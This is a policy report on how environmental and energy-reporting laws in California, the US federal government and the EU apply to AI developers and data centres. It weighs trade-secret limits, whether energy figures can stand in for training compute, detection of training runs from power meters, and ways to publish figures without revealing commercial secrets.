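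States have less freedom to require disclosure when it would destroy the value of a trade secret. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients in order of quantity and allowed the state to publish them. The court considered this an unconstitutional taking of the companies' trade secrets. A public-health purpose therefore doesn't always justify forced disclosure, but there is less reason to protect an annual energy total than an ingredient list.

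xAI, now SpaceXAI, recently made a similar argument about training data. It sued over a California law that requires AI developers to publish a summary of the data they used to train their models, arguing that the law took its trade secrets and compelled it to speak. A district court refused to suspend the law, and the state has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Training data reveals far more about a developer's methods than electricity use does, so if xAI can't keep even a summary of its data private, a developer would struggle to block disclosure of an energy total on the same grounds. The comparison isn't exact, because a summary can be vaguer than an energy total.

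### California's emissions law

California's Climate Corporate Data Accountability Act, known as SB 253, covers US companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in total annual revenue, wherever they earn it. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) cites an estimate in the appeals court's opinion that the law covers about 1,971 companies. These companies must report Scope 1 and 2 emissions every year, including emissions outside California, and were due to add Scope 3 in 2027.

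The state regulator, the California Air Resources Board, set the reporting deadline for 10 August 2026, then moved it to 10 November (O'Melveny, *California Greenhouse Gas Reporting Update*, 2026). The detailed rules took effect on 12 October, four weeks before the reports were due (WilmerHale, *Climate Disclosure Update*, 2026).

The public still doesn't know what the largest AI developers filed. Marketplace covered the new reports on 16 November but gave no figures from OpenAI's or Anthropic's filings, and no outlet appears to have since reported any for either company or for SpaceX.

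The regulator planned to be lenient in the first year, according to FBT Gibbons' *Ninth Circuit Pauses SB 261 Climate Risk Reporting*. In November 2025, it said companies that had not been collecting data could send a letter instead of their 2026 figures, Particle.news' *Ninth Circuit Pauses California's SB 261* reported. If the final rules kept that option, a developer that had never measured its emissions could have complied without revealing anything about them.

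### The Ninth Circuit's ruling

The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups challenged SB 253 in 2024, along with SB 261, a law on climate-related financial risks. They argued that the laws compelled speech, conflicted with the federal Clean Air Act and burdened trade between states. They also objected to the cost of compliance, according to *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026). None of these objections from SB 253's strongest opponents depended on emissions totals being trade secrets. That may be only weak evidence about how valuable the totals are, because each company would have to prove its own secret, which is awkward in a lawsuit brought by associations.

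The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people say things as well as its power to silence them. Courts allow more regulation of commercial speech, such as product warnings. The usual test for these rules, intermediate scrutiny, requires a substantial state interest and a rule that directly advances it without going much further than necessary. For other compelled speech, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive. It requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

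A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on 9 November, a day before the deadline. The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they contain facts about a company's own operations that matter to investors. It wrote that "emissions disclosures function like product warnings in capital markets", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). Companies that report their emissions don't have to accept blame for them or endorse the state's climate policy.

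The court accepted two of California's reasons for requiring the reports: to give investors accurate emissions data and to reduce emissions. For the second, it relied on studies in which mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting reduced emissions by about 7 to 8%. It rejected a third reason, preventing companies from misleading the public about their environmental record, because the state hadn't shown that misleading statements were routine among companies that discuss climate change. The business groups said that California could have exempted private companies or estimated emissions itself, but the court did not think the law had to be that narrow. An exemption for private companies would matter for AI, since OpenAI and Anthropic grew so large while private.

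The majority treated Scope 3 differently because it covers emissions from sources that the reporting company doesn't own or directly control. According to King & Spalding's *Ninth Circuit Hears Oral Argument on California's SB 253 and SB 261* (2026), the Chamber had argued that companies would have to answer for other people's emissions. The court found Scope 3 information too remote from a company's own operations to count as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny.

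Morrison Foerster explains why the Scope 3 rule probably failed that test. Companies would have to collect data from suppliers and customers or rely on industry averages, and the court thought neither would be accurate enough to justify the burden. It suggested voluntary reporting or estimates by the state as less burdensome alternatives. It also saw only a weak link between Scope 3 emissions and investors' decisions, and California had submitted no evidence that reporting them reduces emissions.

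The court decided only whether California could enforce the laws while the case continues. The district court must still rule on the merits and decide whether the Scope 3 requirement can be separated from the rest of SB 253. If it can't, California will probably lose the Scope 1 and 2 reports as well.

### Why rented computers matter

Carbon-accounting firms such as Watershed, which Anthropic hired, usually start with a client's energy bills. But when a developer rents computing power by the hour, the cloud company gets the electricity bill.

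Suppose a cloud company rents computing equipment with a capacity of 100 megawatts to one AI developer. At 70% of capacity, the equipment uses 613 gigawatt-hours a year. If the local grid emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that electricity use causes about 245,000 tonnes of emissions a year. The developer may be able to classify these emissions as Scope 3 and leave them all out of its California report.

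The cloud company probably also earns more than $1 billion, so it has to report these emissions publicly, but it would combine them with emissions from its other customers and businesses. A reader of Microsoft's total can't tell how much of it comes from OpenAI, and SpaceX's total may combine emissions from its own models, Anthropic's use of Colossus and rocket launches.

The emissions involved could be large. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing, according to the campaign group Climate Power's *Anthropic Is Now a Worse-Polluting Data Center Company Than Elon Musk* (2026). If Anthropic can classify the resulting emissions as Scope 3, its Scope 1 and 2 report might cover little more than emissions from its offices and any data centres it controls itself.

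How a developer classifies emissions from electricity depends on who controls the equipment. A developer that leases a whole building and runs its own servers may have to count them under Scope 2, whereas one that buys access to a shared cloud has a better case for counting them under Scope 3. Two developers could therefore train the same model on the same chips and report very different totals because they had signed different contracts. Reports may become more complete as developers build more of their own infrastructure. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres and, according to Climate Power, is reportedly investing $3.4 billion in additional gas infrastructure. Emissions from any turbines Anthropic owned or controlled would be Scope 1.

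The court's reasoning also fits rented computing less well than most supply chains. A carmaker may have to guess how much steel its suppliers' suppliers used, but a cloud company can meter the electricity for a customer that occupies an entire data hall. The chips also run the developer's own model on its instructions. A law that required developers to report only the electricity used by the computing they rent might therefore be easier to defend than California's general Scope 3 rule. No court has considered such a law, and the judges' objection to reporting on third parties could still apply.

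### What federal agencies can keep confidential

The Freedom of Information Act protects confidential commercial information as well as trade secrets, so a company doesn't always need to prove that a figure is a trade secret to keep it from being released. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a newspaper had asked for each shop's food-stamp payments. The Supreme Court held that an agency can withhold commercial information if its owner keeps it private and gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The shops didn't have to prove that publication would cause them substantial competitive harm. A data-centre operator could use the same argument for electricity figures it had given to an agency in confidence, even if the figures had little value to a rival.

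The Clean Air Act lets companies protect trade secrets in the records they give regulators, but it makes an exception for "emission data". A developer that burns gas at its data centre can't use this protection to keep its turbines' emissions secret. If it buys the same amount of electricity from the grid instead, it has no direct emissions from generating it to report.

The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, makes a similar distinction between output and costs. It publishes the fuel use of individual grid-connected power plants with a capacity of at least one megawatt, including many run by factories and other businesses, but withholds what unregulated plants pay for their fuel. The agency knows much less about electricity customers, because utilities report their sales to it by broad groups such as residential, commercial and industrial. A data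 centre's consumption is therefore combined with that of shops, offices or factories.

In early 2024 the EIA used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners, whose sites, like AI data centers, are warehouses full of computers, to report their electricity use. An industry group and a mining company sued, arguing mainly that the agency had not followed the rules for approving surveys. A federal judge in Texas temporarily blocked the survey, and the EIA dropped it and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The case did not establish that miners' electricity use was a trade secret.

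The EIA has more recently turned to pilot surveys of data centres. It already protects companies' answers in its survey of commercial buildings under a federal law on confidential statistics. The law allows officials to use the answers only for statistical purposes, and anyone who deliberately reveals them can face up to five years in prison. The agency publishes averages and totals by type of building and region, along with records for individual buildings with identifying details removed or masked.

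A compulsory data-centre survey on those terms could give forecasters figures they now guess, such as how hard servers work and how much power they draw when idle. Operators would have little reason to fear competitors, as long as the EIA did not publish a regional total dominated by one company, or an anonymous record of a site so large that rivals could recognise it. Residents would still have to get figures for a nearby site from the operator, a permit or a public-records request.

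## Can environmental reporting lead to transparency about computing power?

Environmental reports can help a regulator check what developers say about their computing power, but they are a poor substitute for reporting it directly. A large company's yearly energy total doesn't show whether it trained a very large model, and the power readings that could reveal training are far more detailed than anything environmental laws require. Environmental rules have led the EU to ask for a few compute figures, which the public can't see. Most of the pressure for compute reporting comes from people concerned about safety.

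### Why regulators want compute figures

Regulators use training compute as a rough guide to how capable a model will be. Developers plan how much compute to use before training starts, whereas tests for dangerous abilities need a working model. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models start at about 10²³ operations, according to the online encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Above 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", meaning it could cause serious harm on a large scale. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, is above the systemic-risk threshold, and the 70B version is below it.

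Large training runs are also hard to hide because they need thousands of chips, which need power and cooling. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that a run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy about 20,000 H100s for two years. They would draw 32 megawatts on average, as much as 26,000 American homes. Satellites can readily detect sites above about 10 megawatts. The estimate is low because it implies that the chips run at about 80% of their peak speed. At the 35% that Meta achieved, the run would need about 46,000 chips and 73 megawatts.

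Environmental reporting could help regulators obtain compute figures in two ways. Regulators could use energy data as a proxy to estimate compute. Governments could also treat environmental reporting as a precedent and reuse its meters, registers and legal powers to collect compute figures directly.

### Energy as a proxy for compute

A regulator or rival that knew the energy and chips used in a training run could estimate the run's compute to within about a third. But environmental laws usually require yearly totals for a company or site, and seldom require figures for single runs.

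A small yearly energy total can rule out a large training run. Suppose a developer uses only H100 chips, and they consumed 1 gigawatt-hour (GWh) in a year. Even at peak speed with 16-bit numbers, they could have performed only 5.1 × 10²⁴ operations, so the developer can't have crossed the EU threshold that year.

The EU's register of data centres could be useful in the same way. It covers sites of at least 500 kilowatts, which is enough to power about 345 H100s. At Meta's utilisation, those chips could perform about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, and even chips twice as efficient would not reach the threshold of 10²⁵. A complete register would therefore list nearly every EU site where a developer could reach the threshold within a year. But only about a third of eligible sites had reported by April 2026. The register also doesn't cover sites outside the EU, although the AI Act applies to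 models sold in the EU wherever developers train them. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 in Texas, for example.

A large total reveals much less. A site with 100 megawatts of computing equipment could reach 10²⁵ operations in about five days with H100s, so its electricity use for a year could include anywhere from zero to more than 70 training runs of that size. If overheads were similar to Olmo 3's, each run would use about 11 GWh, or 0.4% of the electricity that Microsoft's data centres in Boydton use in a year.

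Near the threshold, even a figure for a single run may be too imprecise. Llama 3.1 70B took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, but an estimate based on its energy use gives 7.5 to 11 × 10²⁴. A regulator who relied on that estimate couldn't tell whether the model was above or below the threshold.

New chips also change the relationship between energy and compute. Parshall calculates that Nvidia's liquid-cooled GB200 servers need roughly half as much power as H100 servers for the same computing capacity. If a government had set a limit in megawatt-hours based on H100s, a developer using GB200s could do about twice as much training without exceeding it.

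When a developer rents computing capacity, the electricity it uses may appear only in the cloud company's total. To find out how much that developer used, a regulator would have to get readings for that customer from the cloud company.

### Verifying AI agreements with power readings

Some researchers want to use power readings to check whether developers or governments are keeping to an agreement that limits training. According to Parshall, inspectors have to account for all the chips that could train a model and confirm that operators use the declared chips as they said they would.

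For the first task, inspectors could look for undeclared electricity use. When cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year from the Canadian utility BC Hydro, it compared the power entering parts of its network with the power recorded by customers' meters, and cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each growing site drew 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s with their servers and cooling. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned about superintelligence, would require any cluster larger than 16 H100s to be registered. The EU's data-centre register starts at about 20 times that size, so inspectors enforcing such a treaty would also need to find sites much too small for the register.

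The second task requires much more frequent readings. Large training runs repeat a cycle about once a second, in which the chips draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they exchange results. Inference has no regular cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) present a program that looks for the training cycle in readings from a site's main power meter. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs that operators made no attempt to hide, and wrongly flagged 1% of the five-minute samples in which the site was mainly running inference.

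A day contains 288 five-minute samples, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest site. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the rate to 0.1% by combining a day's readings, and still caught at least 87% of the runs that simulated operators tried to hide. An inspector who monitored 1,000 honest sites would then get about one false alarm a day, few enough for people to follow up.

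These results still need testing at a real data centre. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) pointed out in April that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, and that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Kimpson and colleagues have since published rates, but only for simulated sites. They also acknowledge that other work with a similar cycle would set off their detector. A detector of this kind shows that a site is training a model, but not how many operations the training takes.

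Environmental reports can't replace the meter that Kimpson and colleagues' method depends on. The program needs at least two readings a second, or about 63 million a year, whereas an operator's report gives one total. Even hourly figures would average out the cycle. The operator also compiles its own report, while the method requires a meter that the operator doesn't control.

### What the EU AI Act requires

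The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires developers of general-purpose models to keep one document that includes the number of parameters, the computing resources used in training, the training time and the model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources.

Under the law, some developers are therefore expected to calculate energy from compute, whereas the proxy argument depends on calculating compute from energy. An energy figure calculated from a developer's own compute figure can't reveal a mistake or a lie in that figure, because the two will always agree. The regulator can check the compute figure independently only if the energy is metered.

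Suppose a developer told the regulator that it used 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, but its meters recorded 42 GWh for the training run. If the chips were H100s and the overheads resembled Olmo 3's, the chips would have run at only about 9% of their peak speed. The regulator would have good reason to ask why, though the explanation might be innocent, since the chip-hours Meta reported for its smallest Llama 3.1 model imply only about 14% of peak speed.

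The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers may choose to sign to show that they comply, includes a form for this information. The table shows how precise each figure should be and who can see it. The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

| Figure | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
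|---|---|---|---|
| Training energy | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Not shared |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Not shared |
| Chip-days used in training | One significant figure | Not shared | Not shared |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Not shared |
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
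| Compute for a sample inference task | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | Not shared |

The form gives national authorities a precise figure for energy but only a rough one for compute. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, they would see "10²⁵" for compute and 22,000 megawatt-hours for energy. If they guessed that the chips were H100s, they could use the energy figure to estimate the compute at 3.3 to 5.0 × 10²⁵ operations. The drafters either didn't think energy revealed much about compute or overlooked this calculation.

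Officials see these figures only if they ask for them. The AI Office has to state the legal basis and purpose of each request and may ask only for what it strictly needs. National authorities have to go through the AI Office. Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who receives the information to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information. The code encourages developers to consider publishing their documentation but doesn't oblige them to. Developers only have to record their energy consumption and hand it over on request, although *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, describes the law as requiring them to "disclose" it.

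A company that builds a product on someone else's model doesn't receive the energy figure, so it can't use the form to calculate its Scope 3 emissions. Developers of many open-source models don't have to fill in the form unless their models pose a systemic risk.

A developer can also enter "N/A" for the energy figure if a cloud company hasn't given it the information it needs for an estimate, but it must say what is missing. This is fair to a small firm, but OpenAI or Anthropic could probably insist on getting the information in their contracts. The form also lets each developer choose how to measure energy, as long as it describes the method. Two developers' figures for the same run could differ by a factor of two if one counted only the chips and the other counted the whole building.

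### Enforcement by late 2026

The AI Office could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

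The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers. Mätzler adds that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies and concerned safety, security and copyright. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) says they also covered transparency, mainly for companies that had not published summaries of their training data. None of these accounts mentions energy, although officials could request energy data along with the rest of a model's documentation.

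*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions in November about recent safety incidents. The same month, three campaign groups urged EU leaders to use the law's stronger powers, including fines. They objected that the strictest duties depend on developers' statements about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those statements, including any about compute. Metered energy data could help with that, but the groups' letter, as Uuk summarises it, doesn't propose using it.

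### Has one kind of reporting led to the other?

The best example of an environmental duty producing a compute figure is in the code's form. Annex XI requires a model's energy consumption, which includes inference. For inference, the form instead requires the number of operations in a sample task, on the grounds that energy use depends on too many things besides the model. Developers have to give this figure only to officials who ask for it.

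The Commission may go further. In April and May 2026, it consulted developers on how to measure AI's energy use, as part of a study that could lead to a public label for energy and emissions. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission considers compute, electricity and hardware data all necessary for a full picture. The Commission has not yet required this data in its measurement rules, but if it did, developers would have to report more about their hardware for environmental reasons.

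The EU's data-centre rules, which are meant to improve efficiency, require operators to report their servers' computing capacity as well as their energy use. But Article 5(5), the secrecy clause in those rules, covers both figures, so officials receive some compute figures that no one else can see.

Voluntary reporting has had similar results. Wan and colleagues place energy and emissions in the "compute" group of their transparency index. When the index's organisers asked companies to submit reports in 2024, several revealed their training compute and hardware for the first time. In 2025, AI21 Labs stopped disclosing its compute, energy and carbon figures. This is only one case, but a company that becomes more secretive about one of these may withhold the others too.

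The index may have had a more lasting influence on the law. Wan and colleagues say its 2023 edition was incorporated into the AI Act's transparency requirements. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's founders, also vice-chaired the group that wrote the code's transparency chapter. But the index covered energy and compute from the start, so it doesn't show that environmental reporting came first and made compute reporting possible.

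Secrecy has also spread from computing power to energy, since commentators now explain missing energy figures with the competitive argument that OpenAI used for withholding GPT-4's training compute. There is no sign, however, that the AI Act's confidentiality rules were copied from the data-centre regulation. EU laws commonly require officials to protect business secrets, and Article 78 of the AI Act doesn't label every figure a secret in advance, as Article 5(5) of the data-centre regulation does.

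Compute reporting can develop without an environmental precedent. Legislators set the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations because they were worried about dangerous models. Many of the meters Parshall proposes to use are already in place because utilities need to bill customers and protect their lines.

### The risks of combining the two aims

Campaigners who present energy data as a way to measure compute could strengthen the case for secrecy. If a regulator can work out a developer's training compute from an energy figure, a competitor may be able to do the same, and the developer can cite the regulator's argument when it claims a trade secret. Campaigners also can't easily claim that published energy figures would reveal a lot about compute to the public but little to rivals.

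This conflict is less serious for figures that developers give to a regulator in confidence. The AI Office can ask which chips a developer used and how much data it trained on, but a rival can't. An energy figure that is of little use to a rival could therefore still help the AI Office check the rest of the form.

Companies might also resist an environmental law more strongly if they thought officials would use it to restrict AI. An operator willing to report a yearly total might fight a rule that required readings every second. There is no good test of how likely this is. Microsoft and DIGITALEUROPE lobbied for secrecy in the EU's data-centre rules even though those rules weren't linked to restricting AI, so keeping the two aims separate wouldn't guarantee cooperation.

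A climate law might also not provide a legal basis for pursuing a safety aim. The Ninth Circuit accepted two reasons for California's emissions reports, informing investors and reducing emissions, but neither would clearly justify requiring a developer to report the number of operations in a training run. If California added that requirement to its emissions law, it would probably need a separate justification, and a court might find that the evidence about emissions doesn't support the requirement.

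*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies a "specification gap" in laws on training data between what legislators say a disclosure is for and what companies have to disclose. For example, a short summary of a model's training data can't show a writer whether the model was trained on a particular book. A yearly energy total would leave a similar gap if legislators wanted to know about large training runs, and they might put off asking companies to report compute because they believed they had already dealt with the issue.

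Combining the aims could also broaden political support. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres, according to surveys cited in Uuk's newsletter. People who object to a data centre's water use and people who fear superintelligence could support the same disclosure bill. The bill could require separate disclosure of energy and compute and give a reason for each, which would avoid the specification gap and make the bill easier to defend in court.

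### The US federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed three main bills on the most advanced AI models, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The comparison mentions no duty to report energy use or training compute, but it is short and could have left one out.

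The FRONTIER Act sets the fewest requirements. Its original July version required model cards, risk management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Meta has published energy figures in model cards, but requiring model cards wouldn't lead to more energy reporting unless the regulator also required them to include energy figures.

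The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The regulator could presumably ask for compute figures when deciding whether to approve one, much as the AI Office can ask for a model's documentation.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating compute. It would let a federal AI centre, CAISI, make companies set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is one of the main inputs. CAISI couldn't enforce a limit on it without knowing how much a company used, so this could lead to compute reporting even if the bill doesn't mention such reporting. CAISI could then use metered energy data to help check what companies reported. But most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

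A Californian bill introduced in December by State Senator Josh Becker addresses computing power more directly. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that large developers would have to publish monthly, independently verified figures for how they divide their computing resources between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. The bill would also cap the compute they use to build more capable systems. Becker is seeking the usage figures through an AI safety law, even though California already has an emissions-reporting law that covers the largest developers.

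## Can the figures be published without giving the secrets away?

Developers and governments can publish energy data in forms that are of little use to rivals, but some of these forms are also of little use to the public. A ratio such as PUE doesn't show how much electricity a site uses, and a national total doesn't show any single site's use. Other forms are more useful to the public. A training energy figure published a year late has lost much of its commercial value but still helps researchers, and a graded test score lets customers compare models without exact figures.

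### Totals for a company, region or country

Rivals can learn almost nothing about any one model from a company's yearly total, but the total is just as uninformative for people who live near one of the company's data centres. Microsoft's table of 29 locations is a compromise, since residents can see roughly what is happening in their area but the table doesn't give figures for each building.

A total that covers very few sites can reveal one site's figure. The EU's 2024 regulation allows average efficiency figures for a type or size of data centre to be published only if the group contains at least three sites. This minimum doesn't apply to each country's total energy and water use, which the EU publishes along with the number of reporting sites. If only two sites reported in a small country, each operator could subtract its own consumption from the total and learn the other's exactly. Even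 three sites may be too few if one is much larger than the others. If they used 900, 50 and 50 gigawatt-hours (GWh), the total of 1,000 GWh would be only 11% above the largest site's figure.

### The EU's A-to-G label

The EU chose ratios for the public label it adopted in September 2026. Every site that reports to the EU's database will get two grades, one for PUE and one for water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of fresh water a site takes in per kilowatt-hour of computing energy. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027, according to CircleID's *EU Sets Sustainability Labels for Larger Data Centers*. The thresholds below come from a March draft, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026). The adopted version has the same limits for grades A and G.

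| Grade | PUE | WUE (litres per kilowatt-hour) |
|---|---|---|
| A | up to 1.15 | up to 0.1 |
| B | up to 1.25 | up to 0.2 |
| C | up to 1.35 | up to 0.4 |
| D | up to 1.5 | up to 0.6 |
| E | up to 1.7 | up to 0.8 |
| F | up to 1.9 | up to 1.0 |
| G | above 1.9 | above 1.0 |

In the draft, the label also lists the site's name, operator, location, size band, opening date and shares of renewable electricity, but not its total energy or water use.

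Suppose one data centre has 10 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment and another has 500 MW. Both run at 70% of capacity and have a PUE of 1.2, so both get a B. The first uses 74 GWh a year and the second 3,679 GWh, which is fifty times as much and more than Microsoft's data centres in Boydton use. The size band helps a little, because the smaller site is in the 2–10 MW band and the larger one is in the top band, which covers everything above 10 MW. But if the smaller site had 10.1 MW, the two labels would show the same band and grade.

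Tech companies can still keep their electricity and water use secret under the scheme, because nobody can work out a site's consumption from its PUE or WUE alone. *Nå kommer EU med nye miljøkrav til datasentrene* (Ulvin, 2026) reports that Jutta Paulus, a Green member of the European Parliament, welcomed the scheme because she thought it would end this secrecy.

The renewable shares could sometimes reveal more. If a label showed that a site got 2% of its electricity from its own solar panels, and a rival estimated from satellite images that the panels produced 5 GWh a year, the rival could calculate that the site used about 250 GWh a year. If the share had been rounded to the nearest whole number, the total could be anywhere from 200 to 333 GWh.

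PUE also ignores how efficiently the computers work, a gap that the Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) criticises. Suppose a site's servers use 100 GWh a year and its cooling and other overheads use 20 GWh. If the operator installs new servers that do the same work with 50 GWh, and the overheads fall to 15 GWh, the site's electricity use drops by 46%, but its PUE rises from 1.2 to 1.3 and its grade falls from B to C.

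Grades can also improve while total consumption grows. In the main text of its March draft of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), the European Commission notes that cutting PUE from 1.6, the estimated European average, to 1.2 would save 25% of a site's electricity. The EU also wants to triple its data-centre capacity. If it achieved both, and operators used the new capacity as heavily as the old, data centres would use 2.25 times as much electricity.

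### Climate and green certificates

CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, objects that the scheme applies the same criteria in Finland and southern Spain (Peters, 2026, *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities*). A data centre in a hot region has to use more electricity or water for cooling, so it may get a worse grade than an equally well-run site in the north. An explanatory document will accompany each label but won't change the grade. The objection is fair for comparisons across Europe, but the Commission intends the scheme particularly for comparisons within a region, and the draft label includes a measure of how hot the local weather was.

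CCIA Europe also warns that a better water grade may require more energy. Evaporating water cools servers with little electricity. The same building might have a PUE of 1.15 (grade A) and a WUE of 0.9 (grade F) with evaporative cooling, or a PUE of 1.3 (grade C) and a WUE of 0.05 (grade A) with dry cooling. Publishing the two grades separately at least makes the trade-off visible. The label sets no limits, so the group overstates its case when it describes the scheme as restricting evaporative cooling. Limits may come later, since the Commission plans to propose minimum performance standards in the second quarter of 2027, according to ManagEnergy's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026).

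Microsoft supported grades for both ratios, although in 2024 it had opposed releasing sites' electricity figures. CircleID reports that it asked for a looser water scale, with the best grade below 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour and the worst above 2.0. If Google counts water the way the EU does, a site with its company-wide ratio of 1.15 litres would get a G on the Commission's scale but a grade near the middle of Microsoft's.

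Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, warns that data centres running on fossil fuels could earn high ratings by buying certificates for renewable power. But the grades depend only on PUE and WUE, so certificates can raise the renewable share shown on the label but not the grade.

The July draft made the renewable share easier to raise. In March, certificates had to come from the data centre's own electricity market area and, where certificates with enough detail existed, match its consumption in 15-minute periods. The July draft accepted certificates from connected areas and dropped the time-matching, though it added a separate, stricter figure for new clean-power capacity, according to Linklaters. Companies and lobby groups had argued that the original rule would raise costs, reports CBINEWS, a Chinese trade site, citing the *Financial Times*.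 Under the July draft, a site that runs on gas power at night could show a high renewable share by buying certificates for solar power from a neighbouring country. Residents would learn little from that share, or from market-based emissions, about the power stations supplying the site.

### Ranges and rounding

Rounding a training energy figure has to be coarse to hide how much compute was used. If Meta had rounded its 21.6 GWh for Llama 3.1 405B to 20 GWh, a rival's compute estimate would have been 7% lower, a small change compared with the uncertainty about utilisation. If Meta had said only that training used between 10 and 100 GWh, the estimate would have ranged from 1.5 × 10²⁵ to 2.3 × 10²⁶ operations. Readers would still have learned that training took as much electricity as roughly 1,000 to 10,000 American homes use in a year.

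The EU could safely publish a site's capacity in narrower bands. It could divide its top size band at 30, 100 and 300 MW, which would separate a 10.1 MW site from a 500 MW one. Epoch AI's capacity estimates are usually more precise than these bands, so a well-funded rival would learn little from them about a site it already tracks.

Bands could also hide how busy a site is. If a rival knows that a site has 100 MW of computing equipment, and the operator reports that this equipment used between 300 and 1,000 GWh in a year, the rival can infer only that the load factor was between 34% and 100%. Residents would still know roughly how much electricity the site used. Repeated reports would reveal a little more, because a move into the next band would show that the site's use had just crossed the boundary.

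### Publishing a year later

A developer could also publish exact figures after a delay. Microsoft's table of locations came out about a year after the period it covers.

Suppose OpenAI had promised to publish each model's training energy 12 months after release. The figure for GPT-5, released in August 2025, would have appeared in August 2026. By April 2026, OpenAI was already describing how it had trained a successor, GPT-5.5. A rival that got GPT-5's figure on release day could have used it to decide how large to make its next training run. If such a run takes about three months, as Epoch AI suggests, the rival would have had time for four before the delayed figure came out.

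The delayed figure could still show rivals that OpenAI had found unusually efficient methods, which it might still be using.

Delaying publication works badly for energy per query, which changes quickly. If Google had published its May 2024 figure a year late, customers would have counted about 8 watt-hours per prompt when the true figure was 0.24. A building's power capacity changes more slowly, so a delay would hide little about it. But competitors could learn little from a year-old load factor about how many chips are idle today.

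The EU label has a built-in delay. The Uptime Institute (2025) expected the first labels to use operating data from 2026. A label issued in August 2027 is valid for a year, so by the time it expires, its data would be 19 to 31 months old. Residents need figures before officials approve a site. The March draft lets operators volunteer expected figures for data centres that haven't opened, but the label would still not show total consumption.

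### Testing a closed model

The AI Energy Score measures how much energy models use on ten standard tasks, such as generating text and summarising, and rates them from one to five stars. It ranked 166 models when it launched in February 2025, according to Hugging Face's *Announcing AI Energy Score Ratings*. Several came from Salesforce, one of the project's founders. Two months later, Hugging Face's *AI Models Hiding Their Energy Footprint?* (2025) reported that developers of closed models had not yet submitted any that were in commercial use.

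Figures for individual tasks are still scarce. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) called on providers in November 2026 to disclose them.

Developers can take the AI Energy Score test without handing over their models. They run the benchmark software on their own machines and upload the logs, according to the project's *Submission Portal*. The organisers may publish the energy results but promise not to disclose proprietary configurations. The developer confirms that the logs are unaltered and that it tested the version its customers use. An auditor who watched the test and read the meters could check both claims without seeing the model's parameters.

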